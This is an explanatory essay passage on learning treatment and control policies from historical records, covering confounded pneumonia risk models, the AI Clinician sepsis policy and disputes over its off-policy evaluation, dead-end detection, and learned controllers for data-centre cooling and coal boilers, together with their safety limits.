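Suppose 1,000 people with asthma and 10,000 without it come to hospital with pneumonia. Without intensive care, 20% of those with asthma would die. Doctors send 900 of the asthma patients to intensive care, where 5% die. They give ordinary care to the 100 who look least ill, of whom 8% die. Everyone without asthma gets ordinary care.

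| | With asthma | Without asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Risk of death without intensive care | 20% | 10% |
| Recorded deaths | 45 + 8 = 53 | 1,000 |
| Recorded risk of death | 5.3% | 10% |

A model trained on these records correctly predicts what happens to people with asthma under the present system. But if the hospital then withholds intensive care from everyone whose predicted risk is below 6%, about 200 people with asthma will die instead of 53.

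Ten times as many records would give the same 5.3%, only more precisely. Recording who went to intensive care would help only partly. Among patients who got ordinary care, those with asthma still died less often (8% against 10%), because doctors had picked the mildest asthma cases for ordinary care. If doctors had sent all 1,000 patients with asthma to intensive care, the records would contain no others with asthma to compare them with.

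### Reading the model

Caruana and colleagues trained a type of model called a GA2M, which is nearly as flexible as a neural network but which people can inspect piece by piece. It predicts the probability of death p from

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here β₀ sets the average risk, and each fⱼ is a curve showing how one fact, such as age, raises or lowers the total. The terms fᵢⱼ do the same for pairs of facts, such as age and cancer. An extra point in the total multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. The model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, so making the model readable sacrificed little or no accuracy on these data.

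The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. So did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two effects the original researchers had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the cause is the same as for asthma, that these patients get earlier and more intensive care.

Other curves showed gaps in the records. Patients without a result for one common blood test had a lower risk, presumably because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy. The database stored normal heart rates as zero, so the model's data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120.

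An engineer can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. But deleting it assumes that asthma makes no difference, which the doctors believe is wrong, and the records don't show how high a redrawn term should be. Retraining without the asthma column may not remove the pattern either. Caruana and colleagues point out that removing a column changes the curves for correlated ones, so wheezing, for example, could take over part of the effect. They also mention relabelling the patients with asthma as deaths, to reflect the care they needed, but this would treat needing intensive care as the same outcome as dying.

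There may also be similar patterns that nobody has found. Caruana and colleagues imagine a neural network that learns that pregnancy lowers the risk, because pregnant women with pneumonia get intensive treatment, and then recommends sending them home. The researchers decided against neural networks because such patterns could go unnoticed. They chose logistic regression, which had also learned that asthma was protective, but in a single weight that anyone could see and change. Someone still has to recognize that a pattern is wrong, which was easy with asthma but much harder with a history of chest pain.

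### The AI Clinician

The pneumonia models only predicted deaths. Learning a policy that chooses treatments requires estimating what would have happened if doctors had acted differently. The best-known example of such a policy is the AI Clinician, published in 2018, which recommends treatment for sepsis, a severe infection that causes organs to fail. Doctors give these patients intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. They disagree about the right amounts, and the amounts they give vary widely.

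The developers used records of 17,083 admissions to five intensive care units at one Boston teaching hospital, from the public database MIMIC-III. They trained each of 500 versions of the system on a random 80% of these admissions and used the other 20% to choose the best version. They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps and summarised each step with 48 measurements. A clustering program then sorted similar steps into 750 groups, which served as the patient's possible states. For each step, the developers assigned the total fluid and the highest vasopressor dose to one of five levels each (none, or one of four ranges), which gave 25 possible treatments.

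From these records, the program counted how often each treatment in each state led to each other state. It used the resulting probabilities to find the policy with the highest expected reward, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step. The reward was +100 if a patient survived for 90 days and −100 if the patient died.

The developers tested the policy on records of 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units. Its estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' actual decisions. The policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave, and would have had patients on vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give doses close to the recommended ones.

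These values imply a large fall in the death rate. If a record has about 14 steps, as in the Boston data, discounting reduces the reward for survival to about 88. The doctors' value of 56.9 then corresponds to a death rate of about 18%, near the actual rate of 16.4% in those hospitals. The AI Clinician's 84.5 corresponds to about 2%. Changing the doses of two familiar treatments is unlikely to prevent nearly nine in ten deaths from sepsis, and the developers did not claim that it would. They wrote that even a small percentage reduction in deaths would save tens of thousands of lives a year.

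### Grading a policy on other people's decisions

Nobody had treated a patient according to the policy, so its value had to come from what other doctors did. This is called *off-policy evaluation*. The developers used importance weighting, which gives most weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy would have done. The weight of patient n is

wₙ = product over all steps of π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ),

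where π is the probability that the new policy would give the recorded treatment aₜ in state sₜ, and b is the probability that doctors would. The policy's estimated value is the weighted average of the patients' outcomes.

For example, suppose doctors choose a certain treatment in 20% of cases and the new policy always chooses it. A patient's weight is multiplied by 1/0.2 = 5 each time they receive the treatment, so a patient who receives it at three steps in a row counts as 125 patients. A patient who receives anything else at even one of those steps gets a weight of zero.

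Doctors' decisions rarely match the policy's throughout a long stay. If the two agree at each step with 70% probability, independently of the other steps, they agree throughout 34% of three-step stays but 1% of 13-step stays. The evaluation then depends on a few patients, most of whom had unusually short stays.

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) measured this on sepsis patients from the same Boston database. They trained a similar policy, also with 750 states and 25 treatments. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had a weight above zero. Those patients stayed for an average of 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

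With 25 patients, an estimated death rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points in either direction, and unequal weights make it wider.

The AI Clinician's developers knew about this problem and softened the policy for the test. They assumed that it would give the recommended treatment 99% of the time and one of the other 24 the remaining 1%, so that no patient's weight was exactly zero. But if doctors were equally likely to give the recommended treatment or a particular alternative, a single step with the alternative still makes the patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than the recommended treatment would have, so in practice patients with even one disagreement will hardly count.

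Gottesman and colleagues also estimated a policy's value using a simulation built from the records, which uses all the patients. The estimate was about 70 on a scale where 50 meant that nobody died. The simulation therefore greatly overestimated the value of the policy, which had been chosen because it did well in that simulation. Driving policies similarly exploit errors in learned simulators.

### Little treatment for the sickest patients

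The policies that Gottesman and colleagues trained tended to recommend minimal treatment for the most severely ill patients. Nearly all such patients in the records were treated aggressively, and many died anyway. The records contained no comparable patients who went untreated, so the algorithm rated options that doctors rarely or never chose as potentially better than treatments with known bad results.

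Suppose that half of these patients die despite full treatment. On the AI Clinician's scale, ignoring the discount, that treatment is worth 0. A program might value no treatment at 90, because 95% of mildly ill patients survive without any. It would then withhold treatment. This is ignorance of danger even though the records are full of deaths, because all those deaths follow treatment. A pessimistic learner would value the untried option at −100 and continue the treatment.

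The AI Clinician had some protection against this mistake. Its developers excluded any transition that occurred fewer than five times, so the policy could not recommend something doctors had never tried. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) reports that doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states, and less often in the other 237, nearly a third.

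Five cases are also very few when a program picks the best of many options. Suppose that in one state each of the 25 treatments went to five patients, and that every patient had a 50% chance of dying under any treatment. There is about a 55% chance that at least one treatment would have no deaths among its five patients. A program that treats the recorded death rates as the true risks would recommend that treatment as perfectly safe.

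Restricting a policy's choices can cause a different kind of error. When Gottesman and colleagues trained a policy that could only decide when to put a patient on a breathing tube, it chose the tube noticeably more often than doctors did. The policy had no other treatment to choose for a patient who needed more care. The excess disappeared once it could also choose fluids and vasopressors.

### When doing nothing scores best

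In the test results published with the AI Clinician, a policy of never giving either treatment outscored the doctors in most of the 500 versions of the model. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, took this as a sign of a problem with the model or the evaluation. Gottesman and colleagues had already seen the same thing with one of their estimates. They explained that the only patients who match a no-treatment policy are those who never received treatment, and that doctors had left them untreated because they were less ill.

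Komorowski and colleagues agree with this explanation for the no-treatment policy but deny that the same bias explains the score of their own policy, the AI Clinician. If it did, they argue, the AI Clinician would mostly recommend no treatment, whereas it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. This shows that its score doesn't come simply from withholding drugs. But among patients who got vasopressors, those whose doctors happened to follow the policy could still have been less ill in ways that the 750 states miss.

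Jeter and colleagues also argue that the evaluation never grades the policy on the hardest cases. When a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the doctors. But if the policy would have acted differently, that patient gets almost no weight, so the death doesn't count against the policy. Komorowski and colleagues reply that this applies whether the doctors or the policy was right. That is true, but the low weight means the test provides almost no information about those patients, who are the most likely to die.

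The other evidence, that mortality was lowest where doctors gave the recommended doses, has a similar weakness. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between the given and recommended doses for their own learned policy and found the same U-shaped curve. A policy that chose treatments at random and one that never treated anyone also produced this shape, and for vasopressors all three curves were indistinguishable. Sicker patients get higher doses and die more often. Most recommended doses are tiny compared with the largest ones doctors give, so a large gap usually just means that the patient was very ill.

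### Rapid deterioration within four hours

Averaging data over four-hour steps can hide dangerous moments from the learner. Jeter and colleagues point out that a patient's blood pressure can collapse and a doctor can restore it with a vasopressor within a single step. The averages for that step can then show normal pressure together with a dose of the drug. Because the averages show no sign of the collapse, a program could learn from them that patients with normal pressure need vasopressors.

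Jeter and colleagues rebuilt the system with one-hour steps, using 5,366 patients from the Boston database who had received both fluids and vasopressors. They published one patient's course in which blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for long stretches between hours 20 and 35, while their version of the policy recommended no treatment. They blame this partly on the reward, which depends only on whether the patient survives, not on blood pressure during treatment.

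Komorowski and colleagues answer that this was a different model, trained on different patients, and that a single selected example proves nothing. Leaving out patients who never needed the drugs also leaves out the difficult decision of when to start them. They defend the reward by citing earlier trials in which different blood pressure targets did not change mortality, and others in which improving short-term measurements ultimately worsened survival. They concede that four-hour intervals are coarse.

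We can therefore conclude little about the AI Clinician from this example, and the concern about four-hour averages remains. When Komorowski and colleagues used their model to simulate the doctors' own decisions, it predicted a mortality of 22.47%, almost exactly the actual 22.5%. But this tests the parts of the model with the most data, while the recommended policy more often depends on treatments that few patients received.

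The two sides of the dispute also overlap. Komorowski and two other developers of the AI Clinician are co-authors of Gottesman and colleagues' paper. The developers describe the system as a proof of concept that is nowhere near ready for use on patients and needs prospective testing first. Gottesman and colleagues want researchers to keep using hospital records, but they recommend policies that stay close to what doctors already do, and they want researchers to report how many patients an evaluation really uses.

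### Learning which treatments to avoid

Warning against a treatment requires only enough similar patients who received it and did badly, whereas recommending the best treatment requires an estimate for every alternative, including those that few patients received. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses the deaths in the Boston records to find treatments to avoid. It defines a *medical dead-end*, the medical form of an infeasible state, as a state from which the patient will die whatever doctors do.

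Their method estimates two values for each state s and treatment a, with no discount. The first, Q_D, gives −1 when a patient dies and 0 otherwise. Assuming the best possible treatment afterwards, it satisfies

−Q_D(s, a) = P_D + F_D + M_D.

P_D is the probability that the treatment leads to a dead-end, F_D the probability that the patient dies immediately, and M_D the probability that the patient dies later through bad luck despite the best care. So −Q_D is the lowest achievable risk of death after that treatment, and in a dead-end it is 1 for every treatment.

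The second value, Q_R, uses a reward of +1 when a patient recovers and 0 otherwise, so it is the highest achievable chance of recovery. If every patient either dies or recovers, the exact values satisfy Q_R = 1 + Q_D, and either one determines the other. Estimating both is still useful because separate neural networks estimate them from limited data, so each estimate provides a check on the other's errors.

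Fatemi and colleagues want a policy to satisfy what they call the *security condition*: if a treatment leads to a dead-end or immediate death with a probability of at least λ, the policy should choose it with a probability of at most 1 − λ. They prove that a policy meets this condition if

π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a).

If a treatment has a 60% chance of leading to a dead-end, a 10% chance of immediate death and a 10% chance of a later death despite the best care, then Q_D is −0.8, and the policy may choose that treatment at most 20% of the time. In a dead-end the limit is zero for every treatment, so no policy can meet the condition there, and it is useful only before the patient reaches one.

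### Warnings before death

The researchers used records of 19,611 sepsis patients, of whom 1,881 died, again with four-hour steps and 25 treatments. They trained the networks on 75% of these patients, validated them on 5% and tested them on the remaining 20%. Because deaths were rare compared with ordinary steps, each training batch of 64 samples included two taken only from the last steps of patients who died, which is a mild version of the remedy for the curse of rarity.

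A treatment gets a red flag if its Q_D is below −0.25 and its Q_R is below 0.75. A state's value is the median over all 25 treatments, because the highest value may be an overestimate for a treatment with little data. In the test group, more than 12% of the treatments given to patients 24 hours before they died had a red flag, with a false positive rate of 0.6%. Red flags that lasted more than eight hours were more common among patients who died (32.6%) than among survivors (0.5%).

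The method also identified 2.7% of the patients who died as having entered a dead-end up to 48 hours earlier, with a false positive rate of 0.2%. The test group contained 2,660 survivors and 282 patients who died. If the percentages apply to the whole group, about eight warnings were correct and five were false, so a doctor who took each warning as proof that a patient was beyond help would be wrong more than a third of the time.

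The threshold is also far from −1, the value of Q_D that defines a dead-end. Fatemi and colleagues chose −0.25 because it separated survivors from non-survivors best in their data, and they warn against using a flag to deny anyone treatment. Another reason for caution is that their records count some patients as dead from the point when care stopped, for example because doctors disconnected the equipment. If doctors usually stop treating patients in a certain state, nearly all those patients die, and the state looks like a dead-end even if continued treatment would have saved some. The AI Clinician's developers had tried to exclude such patients because decisions to withdraw care don't aim at survival.

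The networks' estimates began to worsen four to eight hours before the first flag, just as doctors sharply increased fluids and vasopressors. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that the choice of treatment may have helped push patients into dead-ends, since other treatments had better estimated values at the time. The same pattern would appear if doctors had noticed a patient getting worse and responded. Patients who survived and patients who died had similar scores beforehand on a standard severity scale, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it, because doctors also see things that the records leave out.

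Like the pneumonia models, the method can rate a dangerous condition as safe. If intensive treatment reliably saves patients with that condition, the records show few deaths among them. Fatemi and colleagues did not test the warnings at another hospital or ask doctors to judge them.

### A narrower question about vasopressin

More recent work has followed Gottesman and colleagues' advice to ask for smaller changes. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to decide only when to start one drug, vasopressin. Septic shock is sepsis with low blood pressure that fluids can't correct. Doctors usually begin with the vasopressor norepinephrine and may then add vasopressin as a second. A policy for this single decision has far fewer ways to differ from a patient's actual care than one that chooses among 25 treatments every four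 hours.

The study, known as OVISS and published in the medical journal JAMA, used records of 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals. According to *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025), a summary by the European intensive care society ESICM, it used 3,608 patients' records for training and the other 10,845 for testing. Most of the test records came from separate datasets.

According to Lesnick's summary on the website JournalFeed, the policy recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, while doctors gave it to 31%. It also recommended starting the drug earlier, at a median of four hours after the onset of shock instead of five, and when patients were receiving less norepinephrine (0.20 instead of 0.37 micrograms per kilogram per minute). After adjustment for recorded differences, patients whose care agreed with the policy had 19% lower odds of dying in hospital (95% confidence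 interval 9% to 27%). Compared with a death rate of 40%, this would correspond to a rate of about 35%.

Even with a single decision, the policy and the doctors often disagreed. For at least 56% of patients, the policy recommended vasopressin and the doctors never gave it. Patients whose care matched the policy may have differed from the others in ways the adjustment missed, as in Gottesman and colleagues' U-shaped curves.

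*ABC'S of AI*, a guide for doctors on how to read such studies, describes the benefit as larger than expected. In randomised trials, the risk of death with vasopressin and similar drugs was 0.95 times the risk without them, with a confidence interval of 0.87 to 1.04, which is consistent with no effect. Those trials mostly tested whether to give the drug, while OVISS examined when to start it, so the results don't directly contradict each other. The guide also notes that some earlier studies suggest that timing matters. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the intensive care specialist Natalie Achamallah cautions that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than doctors do.

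Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) describes a test of VentPilot, a policy for setting ventilators, on records from two hospitals. Patients whose care was closer to the policy's recommendations spent 5.0 more days off the ventilator in a group of 283, and 3.1 more in a group of 1,011. Doctors had not assigned anyone to VentPilot's settings, so the policy may not have caused the difference. Patients who were recovering well may have been easier to ventilate in the recommended way.

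### What random assignment adds

A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning treatments at random, so the groups don't differ systematically in how ill they are. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes one such trial, VASSPR, which assigns whole hospitals to one of two rules for when to add vasopressin. Under one rule, doctors add it when the dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute, and under the other, when the dose reaches 0.4. Each hospital switches rules during the trial, and doctors can depart from either rule when a patient's condition requires it.

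VASSPR tests fixed thresholds rather than a learned policy, but its thresholds lie on either side of the typical starting doses in OVISS, which were 0.20 for the policy and 0.37 for doctors. Current guidelines suggest 0.25 to 0.50, according to the 2026 review *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*. If starting earlier saves as many lives as the OVISS records suggest, a large trial like this should show lower mortality under the 0.1 rule.

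According to a November report, Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026), earlier use of vasopressin in septic shock does not reduce mortality. This makes it more likely that the lower odds of death in OVISS came at least partly from differences between the patients. The learned policy may still have a benefit because it adjusts the timing to each patient, and a drug can help some patients and harm others without changing average mortality.

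Finding out would require a trial that assigns patients or hospitals to the learned policy itself. Doctors could presumably still reject the policy's advice, so the result would also depend on how the advice changes their decisions. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) examines that influence for sepsis.

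## Cooling systems and coal boilers controlled from routine plant logs

Random assignment is easier to arrange in an industrial plant than in a hospital. An engineer can turn a fan slightly up or down at random and record what happens, as long as the plant stays within safe limits. Such experiments are useful because operators ordinarily hold temperatures, pressures and flows in a narrow range for months, so routine logs may not show what each control does. The logs also lack disasters, because alarms and interlocks (automatic switches that shut equipment down) usually act before anything breaks.

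### Settings that always move together

Suppose a model predicts the cooling from one fan and one pump as

cooling = c + a × fan + b × pump.

If the existing controller always runs the fan and pump at the same percentage, the log determines only the sum of their effects, a + b. For example, if raising both by 10 points lowers the temperature by 2°C, the fan may cause the whole drop, the pump may, or each may cause part of it. All three explanations fit the log equally well, and ten more years of the same log would not show which is correct.

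This does no harm while the two settings move together, but a program searching for savings will try to change them separately. If the fan does all the cooling and the model attributes the cooling to the pump, the program will predict that turning the fan down causes no warming, and will turn it down.

*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar problem that Google's researchers met on the server floor of a large data centre, where dozens of units cool hot air by blowing it past cold water. Each unit had a PID controller, which adjusts a setting according to the gap between a measurement and its target. These controllers kept the air leaving each unit a fixed number of degrees warmer than the water entering it, so a model trained on the logs could predict the air temperature by adding that number to the water temperature, without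 learning how the fans and valves affected it.

### Three hours of small random changes

Lazic and colleagues therefore deliberately varied the controls for three hours. Every 30 seconds, their program added a random amount between −Δ and Δ to each fan speed and valve opening, where Δ was small enough to avoid wearing out the hardware. It also kept each setting within a safe range based on past operation. The individual values had mostly occurred before, but the settings no longer moved together.

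The researchers fitted a linear model to these data to predict temperatures and air pressures from the last two and a half minutes of measurements and settings. The controller used the model to find the cheapest sequence of settings, applied the first step and recalculated 30 seconds later.

They compared this with two other models, which each controlled the floor for about a day. One had trained on a week of ordinary logs, and the other on three hours in which the controller always applied what it currently estimated to be best, without deliberate variation. The cost in the table covers fan power and water, in arbitrary units, and counts only readings close to target.

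| Training data | Readings close to target | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Three hours of random changes | 85.8% | 110.2 |
| One week of ordinary logs | 77.2% | 117.9 |
| Three hours of best guesses | 87.9% | 140.4 |

The week of logs contained 56 times as much data as the random changes, but the resulting controller cost 7% more to run and was close to target less often. The best-guess data covered a wider range of settings than the logs, yet produced the most expensive controller. Each model was tested for only one day, and the cooling water was somewhat warmer during the best-guess model's test. But that model was still the most expensive when Lazic and colleagues compared only periods with similar water temperatures and server loads.

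The random changes show what the controls do only within the range that the program explored. For example, a fan's power consumption rises with the cube of its speed. Between 40% and 60% speed, a straight line through the end points is off by at most about 1.5% of full power. Extending that line to full speed gives 52% of full power, about half the true figure. Lazic and colleagues mention that rare conditions may call for further exploration, which they did not attempt. During a heat wave, however, a plant has little room for random changes.

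### A model that ignored its controls

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a more severe case of the same problem. DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane tested a learned controller on the chiller plants of a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building. These plants use chillers, pumps and cooling towers to cool water for air conditioning. Until then, a program of fixed rules had run them, and many of its settings never changed in the log, which covered less than a year.

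Neural networks trained on this log often predicted energy use from the state of the plant, without using the settings. Their error on recorded data was still low, because leaving out a setting that never changes doesn't make predictions worse. But a controller can't use such a model to choose between settings.

The researchers found the fault by taking a recorded moment, changing one setting and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. For example, running two chillers uses more energy than running one at a light cooling load, but less at a heavy load. They collected a few dozen such relationships and decided whether to deploy a new model mainly by how much its predictions disagreed with them on average. They also cut the measurements used as inputs from 176 to 50, so that the networks had to rely more on the settings. This sometimes made predictions on recorded data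 worse, but Luo and colleagues accepted that to get a model that had learned what the controls do.

Even then, the networks did not learn how the number of condenser water pumps affected energy use, although these pumps use a lot of power. One solution was to discard the old program's log and train only on the learned controller's own log, which held about a tenth as much data. That controller deliberately tried a promising but uncertain action 5% of the time.

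### Confidence checks and operator limits

By then, Google had handed some of its own data-centre cooling to a learned controller. An earlier version only made recommendations, which operators checked and carried out. In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control*, Gasparik, Gamble and Gao (2018) announced that the system now controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes it predicts the energy use of many possible actions and removes those in which it has low confidence. It checks the chosen action against the operators' limits, and the local control system then checks that action against its own. Operators can switch the learned controller off at any time, which returns control to the site's conventional rules.

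Google also kept the system to a narrower operating range than it could have used, giving up some savings for safety. Cooling efficiency was 12% better than the historical baseline at launch and about 30% better nine months later.

Luo and colleagues, who used a similar algorithm, give more detail on how such limits work. Their controller had to respect 59 limits on settings and 24 on measurements, such as water temperature. A program can guarantee that a setting stays below its limit, but to keep a measurement below a limit it has to predict the effect of each action. Ten neural networks made these predictions, and for an upper limit u an action passed if

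μ + ασ ≤ u.

Here μ is the networks' average prediction, σ is the spread between their predictions, and α was set to 1. With a limit of 45°F, an action with a predicted temperature of 44°F passes if the spread is 0.5 degrees and fails if it is 1.5. Adding the spread is a form of pessimism, because the predictions usually differ more where data are thin. But networks trained on the same monotonous log can make the same mistake. If all ten have learned to ignore a setting that matters, the spread can be low even though their predictions are wrong.

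Control returned to the old rules if no action passed, or if a measurement exceeded its limit by more than a tolerated amount. This kind of fallback doesn't require records of failures, because engineers wrote its rules from experience and physics. It can wait until a measurement exceeds its limit if the result is a slightly warm building, but that is too late if the plant has already reached an infeasible state.

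The networks also predicted only 15 minutes ahead. A chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so deciding how many to run required a longer forecast, and Luo and colleagues left that decision to hand-written rules.

### Savings in mild weather

The controller cut energy use by about 9% at one site and 13% at the other, in three-month tests where it mostly alternated daily with the old rules. It stayed within its limits about as often as the old rules did. The tests took place between the warm and cool seasons. Savings were smaller in hotter weather and under heavier loads, probably because a controller has fewer choices when equipment runs near its maximum capacity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts this work as evidence for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling, but describes it as two field experiments rather than a broad,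 lasting rollout.

Some of the savings depended on the condition of the equipment. Sometimes the sensors inside the chillers read 2°F higher than the sensor used for the 45°F limit, and the controller learned to set the chillers to 47°F, which produced water at 45°F. If a technician had recalibrated the chiller sensors, the same setting would have produced water 2°F above the limit until the controller adapted. The team retrained the controller every day, partly because such changes are common.

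### A physics-based model for a narrow log

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy without experimenting on the plant first. Their logs came from two server rooms in a commercial data centre in China and covered 20 and 15 months. PID controllers ran the cooling units throughout, and people rarely changed the controllers' targets, so fan speeds and valve openings varied little.

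To compensate, Zhan and colleagues built some physics into the model. A graph links each temperature sensor to the sensors and cooling units near it, so the model does not have to discover the layout of the room from the data. The model also predicts each change in both directions. One part, f, predicts the change from the present state to the next, and another part, g, predicts the change from the next state back to the present one. Training penalises the mismatch

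‖f(z, a) + g(z′, a)‖²,

where z and z′ are compressed descriptions of the present and next states and a describes the settings. For example, if f predicts that an aisle will warm by 0.3°C, g should predict a fall of 0.3°C from the warmer state.

The policy then searches for settings with a high estimated value, with one penalty for departing from the logged settings and another for settings where f and g disagree. The researchers think the second penalty improves the policy's choices where the log has little data. But it can't guarantee that the predictions there are right, because f and g can agree and both be wrong. For example, if both predict no change, the mismatch is zero. The log rules out this error for ordinary settings but not for settings that nobody has tried.

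In 2024 the policy controlled cooling units in the two rooms for more than 2,000 hours in total. The ratio of cooling energy to server energy was 14% to 21% lower than under the PID controllers. The temperature in the cold aisles, which supply air to the servers, never exceeded the 25°C limit.

The data centre's operator introduced the policy first on four units per room, then on six and finally on all 10 or 11. The largest savings, 20% and 21%, came from runs of 55 and 24 hours with the policy controlling every unit. The researchers compared these autumn runs with PID operation in May, so part of the difference may be seasonal. When the policy controlled only four or six units, PID controllers ran at least four others and could have compensated for some of its mistakes.

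The operator would not allow riskier methods in these rooms, so Zhan and colleagues compared several on a small test rig with 22 servers, one cooling unit and a stricter limit of 22°C. Each method ran for six hours at each of three loads. CQL, a pessimistic method that also did badly on the walking robot when the robot's log contained no falls, broke the temperature limit. So did a method designed for learning by trial and error, which has no protection against gaps in a log. The new policy stayed within the limit at every load. The rig's log was more varied than those from the commercial rooms, which should have made the task easier for the methods that failed.

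### Coal boilers

Two of these researchers had earlier worked on a system for coal-fired power stations, described in *DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021). The system recommends settings for the coal mills, air valves and fans that control combustion. Most modern units already burn coal at 90% to 94% efficiency, but raising that by half a percentage point in a 600-megawatt unit would save over 4,000 tons of coal a year.

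DeepThermal used one to two years of logs from each plant, some with readings from more than 800 sensors. Older records were less useful because the equipment had changed and deteriorated. The researchers first trained a simulator on the logs, then trained a policy on a mixture of recorded and simulated steps. The training program checks each simulated step in two ways before using it.

One check tests whether the simulator is stable. The program repeatedly adds a little random noise to the state and settings and measures how much the simulator's prediction varies. If it varies by more than a threshold based on the recorded data, the program discards the step.

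The other check estimates how common that combination of state and settings is in the log. If the estimate p is below a threshold l, the program keeps the step but reduces its reward from r to

r / (1 + κ(l − p)).

With κ = 5, the value used in the paper's benchmark tests, a step whose estimate is 0.2 below the threshold keeps half its reward. The policy can therefore still choose unusual settings if the simulator is stable there and the expected gain is large. The researchers allowed this because a policy that stays too close to the log has little chance of improving on the operators.

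Neither check reliably detects danger. A simulator that ignores a setting, like the first networks of Luo and colleagues, gives the same prediction whatever noise the program adds to that setting, so it will tend to pass the stability check. The penalty for thin data lowers the reward but doesn't change the predicted safety cost, which covers limits on quantities such as pressure and temperature. If the logs contain few violations, the simulator may predict no safety cost for a dangerous step, and the policy will then treat that step as safe but lower in reward.

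Four power stations in China installed the system. The published field results come from six tests, each about one to two hours long, at two of those stations. Peak efficiency in each test was 0.31 to 0.65 percentage points above the starting value. Because these are peak values and there was no matching period of ordinary operation for comparison, normal fluctuation may account for part of the gains. Other measurements also suggest better combustion. In one test, unburnt carbon in the ash fell from 0.56% to 0.38%.

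In *DeepThermal*, operators read the policy's recommendations on a screen and adjusted the boilers by hand. They could ignore advice that looked dangerous, so the tests don't show what the policy would have done alone.

### Pump failures and heat waves

None of these projects reports a test in which someone deliberately disabled a pump, fan or cooling unit. The closest is a trial in one of the Chinese server rooms, when the load on one rack fell sharply and then rose again. The learned policy quickly adjusted the unit it controlled, while a PID controller on another unit left its fan speed unchanged. The trial is good evidence that the policy responds to changes in demand, but all the cooling equipment was working.

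The 2,000 hours without a temperature violation are weak evidence about rare faults. By the rule of three, they show only that violations occur less than about 3 times in 2,000 hours, or 13 times a year, under similar conditions. A fault that happens once every five years has less than a 5% chance of occurring in any given 2,000 hours.

A heat wave and a pump failure would also test different safeguards. A heat wave pushes temperatures beyond the values in the log, which a check for unfamiliar data can detect. When a pump fails, each reading may look ordinary at first, but the cooling command no longer has its usual effect. A model trained on working pumps could still predict with high confidence that the next command will cool the room.

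Design choices that make sense in normal operation can also slow an emergency response. In the Chinese data centre, Zhan and colleagues smoothed the policy's commands by averaging its last five outputs, which were five minutes apart. Suppose the fans are running at 50% when a cooling unit fails, and the policy outputs 100% at its next decision. The averaged command is (4 × 50 + 100)/5 = 60%, and it takes another 20 minutes to reach 100%. If the room starts 3 degrees below its limit and warms by half a degree per minute, it reaches the limit after six minutes. By then the policy has made one or two decisions, so the fans are at 70% at most, unless another safeguard overrides the smoothing.

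The policy's own safety rule was a penalty for high temperatures in its reward. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that this may not ensure safety under some special conditions and suggest adding dedicated safety constraints. When a log contains no failures, engineers have to guard against them with fixed limits and fallback controllers, which cover only the failures the engineers thought of. The limits are also difficult to write. Some of those on Luo and colleagues' list were sometimes impossible to satisfy together, and others forbade actions that were routine under the old rules.

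### Tests outside the logged range

Some recent work tests policies outside the conditions they trained on, though mostly in simulation. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling in data centres, includes a test on larger cooling systems than the one used in training. The learned policy consistently kept server temperatures in the ideal range, while a standard rule-based controller was less consistent because it wasted cooling on lightly loaded equipment. This shows that a policy can handle a larger plant in working order, but not that it can handle a broken one.

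Start-ups and changes of product also take a plant away from its steady state. *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* (2026) notes that disturbances are harder to manage during these transitions. It builds on HOFLON, which learns from past transitions and then chooses actions during operation. On the start-up of a polymerisation reactor and a change of grade on a paper machine, HOFLON outscored both IQL and the best runs in the historical data. Because the log already contains transitions, this also tests improvement on familiar operations.

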